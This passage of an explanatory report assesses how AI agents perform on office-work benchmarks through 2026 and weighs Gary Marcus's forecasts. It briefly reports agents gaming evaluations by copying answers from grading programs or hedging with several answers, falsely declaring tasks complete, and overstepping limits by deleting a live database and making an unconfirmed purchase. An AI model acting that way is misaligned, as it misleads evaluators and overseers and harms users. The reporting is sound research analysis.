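Agents in the original benchmark started every task from scratch, whereas an employee would have to work out how to close the ownCloud pop-up only once. Yang and colleagues built a framework called MUSE that gives an agent a memory. The agent splits a task into smaller ones and attempts them in order. After each attempt, a second agent checks that the reported results are real, the files exist and no data has gone missing. If the work passes, the second agent writes down the procedure for later use. If the work fails, it explains what went wrong, and the first agent makes a new plan.

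MUSE, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, fully completed 72 of the 175 tasks, or 41.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the larger model in the headlines, completed 53 in OpenHands. MUSE's partial completion score was higher, at 51.78%, because it includes partial credit for unfinished tasks.

MUSE had also practised on 18 of the 175 tasks, building up its notes over three rounds, and its final score includes those 18. Including them cannot explain the whole result, because even if MUSE completed all 18, it must have completed at least 54 of the other 157, or 34%. GPT-4o played the simulated colleagues, whereas the original set-up used Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

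To test whether the notes helped with unfamiliar work, Yang and colleagues chose 12 other tasks on which strong agents had scored almost nothing. Gemini 2.5 Pro in OpenHands had earned 5 of the 59 available points on them. MUSE earned 18 without its notes and 24 with them, so most of its gain over OpenHands came from the rest of the framework. The comparison somewhat favors MUSE, because Yang and colleagues chose tasks on which the other agents had done badly.

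An experiment on the 18 practice tasks suggests that checking the work mattered a lot. Without the second agent or any notes, the framework earned 64% of the points and a partial completion score of 43%. Adding the second agent raised the points only to 66% but the partial completion score to 56%. The scoring formula implies that the number of completed tasks roughly doubled, from about four to about eight. The first agent had apparently come close on several tasks but missed something that a second look could catch.

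### Whether errors fall evenly on every step

These experiments make it hard to defend the simplest version of Marcus's compounding argument, in which every step carries the same risk and one error ruins the task. MUSE's second agent caught errors and sent the work back, so at least some errors could be fixed.

The risk of error at each step also depends on the model's tools. With the browser, o3 took 22 steps per task. With the right tools, it took 23 steps but completed a larger share of the tasks. For the compounding formula to fit that increase, o3's error rate per step would have to fall from 6.5% to 3.9%.

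GPT-5 provides a more direct test, because the right tools cut its average from 28.8 steps to 17.5. If each step had remained as risky as before, its completion rate should have risen from 40% to about 57%, but it rose to only 44.6%. A single command may do the work of several clicks and carry more risk, which would make steps a poor unit for measuring errors. Alternatively, most of the remaining failures may have come from particular difficulties that a shorter route did not avoid.

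If failures cluster around particular obstacles, removing one can raise the score quickly, as dedicated tools did for o3. That is encouraging for agent developers, but less so for an employer who cannot predict the next obstacle.

Some obstacles are harder to remove than a pop-up. *TheMCPCompany* includes seven complex tasks in Microsoft's Azure cloud service, and no model completed more than one of them. In one task, a web app would not load because its database was set to the wrong version. GPT-5 failed to find the error log, assumed without evidence that the problem was access permissions, and kept changing settings until its budget ran out. Claude Opus 4.1 found the version mismatch but tried to fix it by changing the app instead of the database, which did not work.

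## Whether agents still fail most office tasks

When researchers ran 2026 models on TheAgentCompany's tasks, the best agent fully completed about half of them, so the 70% failure rate is out of date even on the benchmark that produced it. Whether agents still fail most office work depends on the tasks and how strict the grading is. On tests from 2026, the best agents score from 16% to 98%.

### TheAgentCompany with 2026 models

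In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 174 of the 175 tasks. To find out which tools suit office work, they had each model attempt the tasks with several sets of tools. One set was a catalogue of 60 ready-made functions for actions such as sending a chat message or downloading a file. Another was a shell, a program that runs typed commands and scripts. The table gives the share of tasks completed in full for four of the five set-ups.

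| Tools | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue only | 24.1% | 25.3% |
| Scripts that can only call the catalogue | 29.9% | 24.1% |
| Shell and catalogue | 50.0% | 47.7% |
| Shell only | 50.6% | 47.7% |

Both models completed about twice as many tasks with a shell as with the catalogue alone. The gap was widest in software engineering, where agents need to run code to test their work. A journalist who saw only the first row could have reported in September 2026 that agents still fail three-quarters of office tasks.

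None of these set-ups matches the original, in which agents had a browser as well as a terminal. An agent working from a terminal can send requests straight to the file service without opening its web page, so it avoids the pop-up that blocked many earlier agents. Mak et al. also repaired the simulated colleagues, which had sometimes missed messages or ended conversations too early. These faults may have caused some of the failures in 2024 and 2025.

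The rise from 30% to 51% therefore reflects better models, better tools and a less faulty test, and it is hard to say how much each contributed. The fall in cost is clearer, from $4.20 per task for Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025 to about $0.37 for Opus 4.8 with a shell.

The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.8's 51% success rate runs from 43% to 58%, so it may fail slightly more or slightly less than half of such tasks. Anthropic and OpenAI had both released newer models by the time the paper came out, and 51% probably understates what the best agents could do by the end of the year.

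Mak and colleagues had a language model sort the failures by cause. Agents given a shell most often failed by declaring a task complete without checking it, the kind of mistake the second agent in MUSE was meant to catch. Some agents cheated while the researchers were developing the experiment, either by taking answers from the benchmark's public grading programs or by reading the files describing the simulated colleagues instead of messaging them. The researchers blocked both shortcuts for the runs they reported.

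### Why new tests start with low scores

When APEX-Agents, a test of professional work, came out in January 2026, the best score was 24.0%, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on TheAgentCompany 13 months earlier. Readers could easily mistake this coincidence for a year without progress.

The test comes from Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to write tests and training data for AI. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Teams of professionals first spent five to ten days acting out a client project, which produced an average of 166 files, such as emails, spreadsheets and reports. They then wrote tasks that an agent could do only by working through those files. Professionals estimated that each task would take them a little under two hours on average.

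While writing the tasks, the test makers could see how GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro handled them and revise them to be harder, so a low opening score was likely. This is a reasonable way to make a test, because one that every current agent passes can't show which agent is better. But it also means the opening score reflects the makers' choice of difficulty as much as the agents' ability.

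The same model's coding scores can differ widely between tests. In November 2026, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 98.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-problem version of the older coding test. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* listed it at 16.6% on SWE-bench CLI, a harder test that requires changes across several files. The same Snorkel page lists 15.8% as the best score on a test of building financial models in spreadsheets.

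Scores on *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) started even lower than those on APEX-Agents. More than 250 experts contributed projects they had already completed, many of which had taken them days or weeks. The test covers 55 fields and grades the agents' finished files against the experts' own. At launch in June, the strongest agent, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex framework, passed under half of the easiest tasks and under 10% of the hardest. The tasks include laying out a circuit board and analysing genome data, so most office workers would fail many of them too.

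### Successive models on the same test

Measuring progress requires running older and newer models on the same version of a test. The table shows four such comparisons, all of full completion rates.

| Test | Older result | Newer result |
|---|---|---|
| WorkBench, corrected version | GPT-4o: 69.0% | Claude Fable 5: 97.7% |
| APEX-Agents, original version | Gemini 3 Flash, January 2026: 24.0% | Claude Opus 5, July 2026: 43.5% |
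| APEX-Agents 1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026: 68.6% | Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026: 84.2% |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 30.3% | GPT-6 Astra: 42.6% |

WorkBench has the longest record of results. It has 690 short tasks, such as booking meetings and updating customer records, and a program checks whether the calendar, inbox and other databases end up in the right state. In March 2024 the best agent, GPT-4, completed 43%. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) tested 24 models under the same conditions in June 2026, and Claude Fable 5 completed nearly all the tasks.

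Part of the gain since 2024 came from corrections to WorkBench. The grading of some tasks had not matched their instructions, and fixing this alone raised GPT-4's score from 49% to 57% when Styles and Miller ran it on both versions. The answers have also been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen them in training, and Styles and Miller treat the measured improvement as an upper bound. WorkBench is much easier than TheAgentCompany, where GPT-4o completed 8.6% of the tasks.

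APEX-Agents has two rows because Mercor changed the test. In July 2026 its researchers noticed that some models were giving several answers where the task called for one. The language model that graded the work checked only whether the right answer was present, so models could get credit by hedging. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, explain that the new version gives no credit for hedged answers, contains 80 tasks in each field and supplies information that was missing from some of the original tasks. These changes raised scores overall, so comparing 24% directly with 84% would exaggerate the progress.

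The Opus 5 result, from Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard*, predates that revision, so it is a fairer comparison with the 24%. It is still a gain of nearly 20 points in about six months. On the revised test, the best score rose another 16 points between September and November. But Mercor has published the tasks in both versions and sells similar ones for training, so some of the gain may come from training on such tasks.

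Both OpenAI models ran in Codex on Agents' Last Exam, so the framework is less likely to explain the difference. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best score on the 122 public tasks, at 45.9%. With partial credit it scored 77.4%, so it did much of the work on many tasks that it failed.

### Everyday tasks and usable work

A sceptic could cite *EverydayBench* (November 2026) as a current version of the 70% headline, since only 32.3% of attempts passed across all 23 combinations of model and framework. The benchmark tests lookup, comparison, planning, analysis and the production of customized documents. To pass a task, an agent must score at least 85% overall and reach a minimum mark on every part of the grading scheme. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first place, passing 54.55% of the tasks.

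"AI agents fail two-thirds of everyday tasks" would accurately summarize that average, but it would leave out the leading agents' results, just as the 2025 headlines left out the weaker agents' results. The average also includes models on low settings. GPT-6 Sol passed 30% of the tasks at low effort, where it does less reasoning, and 45% at maximum effort. The 1,771 attempts work out to only 77 tasks per agent, so the top score has a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

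Results are more favourable on OpenAI's GDPval, a set of realistic assignments from 44 occupations. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 88.3% in Mercor's run of the public tasks and 75.8% on Mercor's extension of the test, which adds newly written tasks. The new tasks may be harder, or the model may have benefited from familiarity with the old ones. GDPval originally relied on human judges, and Mercor's percentages do not measure how often an agent beats a professional.

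FrontierCode measures more directly whether an agent's output is usable. Open-source maintainers built its 150 coding tasks, and the grading covers whether a project would accept the agent's changes, including their scope and how well they follow the project's conventions. Opus 5.5 had the top score on Mercor's list, 54.6%. An agent can therefore solve nearly every problem on an older coding test and still often produce work that a maintainer would not accept.

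### Reliability

Completion rates also leave out whether an agent that did a task today would do it again tomorrow. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this separately from accuracy. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks, looking at whether agents gave consistent results, coped with changes such as reworded instructions, recognized when they were likely to fail, and avoided serious harm when they did. For a task that an agent completes in a share *p* of its attempts, they define:

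> Outcome consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of completing each task, while another always completes the same nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth. Both complete 90% on average, but the first scores 0.64 for consistency and the second scores 1. An employer can learn which task the second agent fails and stop assigning it.

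Rabanser and colleagues found that over 24 months of model releases, reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much more. This is strong evidence for Marcus, who complained that agents were unreliable, not that they could do nothing.

The study predates the strongest models of late 2026, and later results are more encouraging. In September, GPT-6 Astra passed 56.3% of the tasks in APEX-Agents 1.1 on all four attempts. The best score for a single attempt was Fable 5.1's 68.6%. An agent with a 68.6% chance of passing every task would pass only about 22% of them four times in a row. GPT-6 Astra's failures must therefore cluster on particular tasks, which makes them easier to anticipate. But Bennett and colleagues saw models find the information they needed on one attempt and not look for it on the next.

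Harmful mistakes, such as emailing the wrong person, have become much less common on WorkBench. GPT-4o made one on 15.1% of the tasks, and Claude Fable 5 made one on 1.9%. At the lower rate, an assistant handling 50 such tasks a day would still make about one harmful mistake a day. In one remaining error, a model was told to book a meeting if a colleague had overdue tasks, and it booked the meeting even though the tasks were only due that day.

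### How much office work the tests cover

Even a perfect score on most of these tests would be weak evidence of how well agents can do many office jobs. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026), Wang, Vijayvargiya, Neubig and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford matched tasks from 43 benchmarks to occupations in O\*NET. The tasks were concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. The researchers estimated that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital, but only 1.4% of the benchmark tasks involved management and 0.3% involved legal work.

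In a mapping of benchmarks to 23 job families, TheAgentCompany includes work from seven and GDPval from eleven. Dealing with other people is part of most jobs but rare in the benchmarks. APEX-Agents and Agents' Last Exam, which the mapping did not include, fill some of the gaps in law and other professions.

The researchers suspect that benchmark makers favour work that is easy to specify and check. If so, agents may do worse on the work that the tests leave out, because companies have fewer clear targets to train them on. No benchmark score can establish whether they do, but the possibility is a good reason not to assume that an agent scoring 84% on APEX-Agents can do 84% of a banker's job.

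### How Marcus's forecasts turned out

Marcus predicted that in 2025 agents would be hyped but far from reliable outside narrow uses, and he was largely right. When the APEX-Agents benchmark launched in January 2026, the most consistent agent, Gemini 3 Flash, passed only 13.4% of the tasks on all eight attempts. GPT-5, released in August 2025, made harmful mistakes on 13% of WorkBench's simple tasks. Rabanser and colleagues also list failures in real use. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator agent bought something without the user's confirmation. Newport's year-end review also sought to explain why agents had not joined the workforce.

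Coding agents are the best counter-example. The evaluation group METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete 50% of the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports that all eight frontier models of the coding-agent era beat the trend set by earlier models, typically handling tasks 3.6 times as long as the trend predicted.

Marcus had allowed for exceptions in "very narrow" uses, but programming hardly fits that description, since it is a large profession with varied work. On the other hand, a 50% success rate is far from reliable. Coding agents showed that an unreliable agent can be very useful when tests catch many of its mistakes, a possibility Marcus gave little weight in his forecast.

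His longer-term forecast was that agents would eventually do a huge share of knowledge work, but probably not this decade outside narrow uses. With at least three years of the decade left, that forecast already looks much weaker than it did in January 2025. The best agent now completes more than four in five of Mercor's tasks in banking, consulting and law on the first attempt, and those fields are not narrow uses. He could still be right, because agents that pass a test may not take over the work. In June 2026, Sun and colleagues saw little economically meaningful use of AI in many professions despite its high benchmark scores.

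The results are less clear on Marcus's claim that language models are the wrong foundation. The agents behind these gains still run on language models, but do much of their work by writing and running programs. On TheAgentCompany, removing that ability halved the completion rate. Marcus could count this in favour of combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. His opponents can answer that the language models wrote the programs themselves, without the separate world models he thought they would need.
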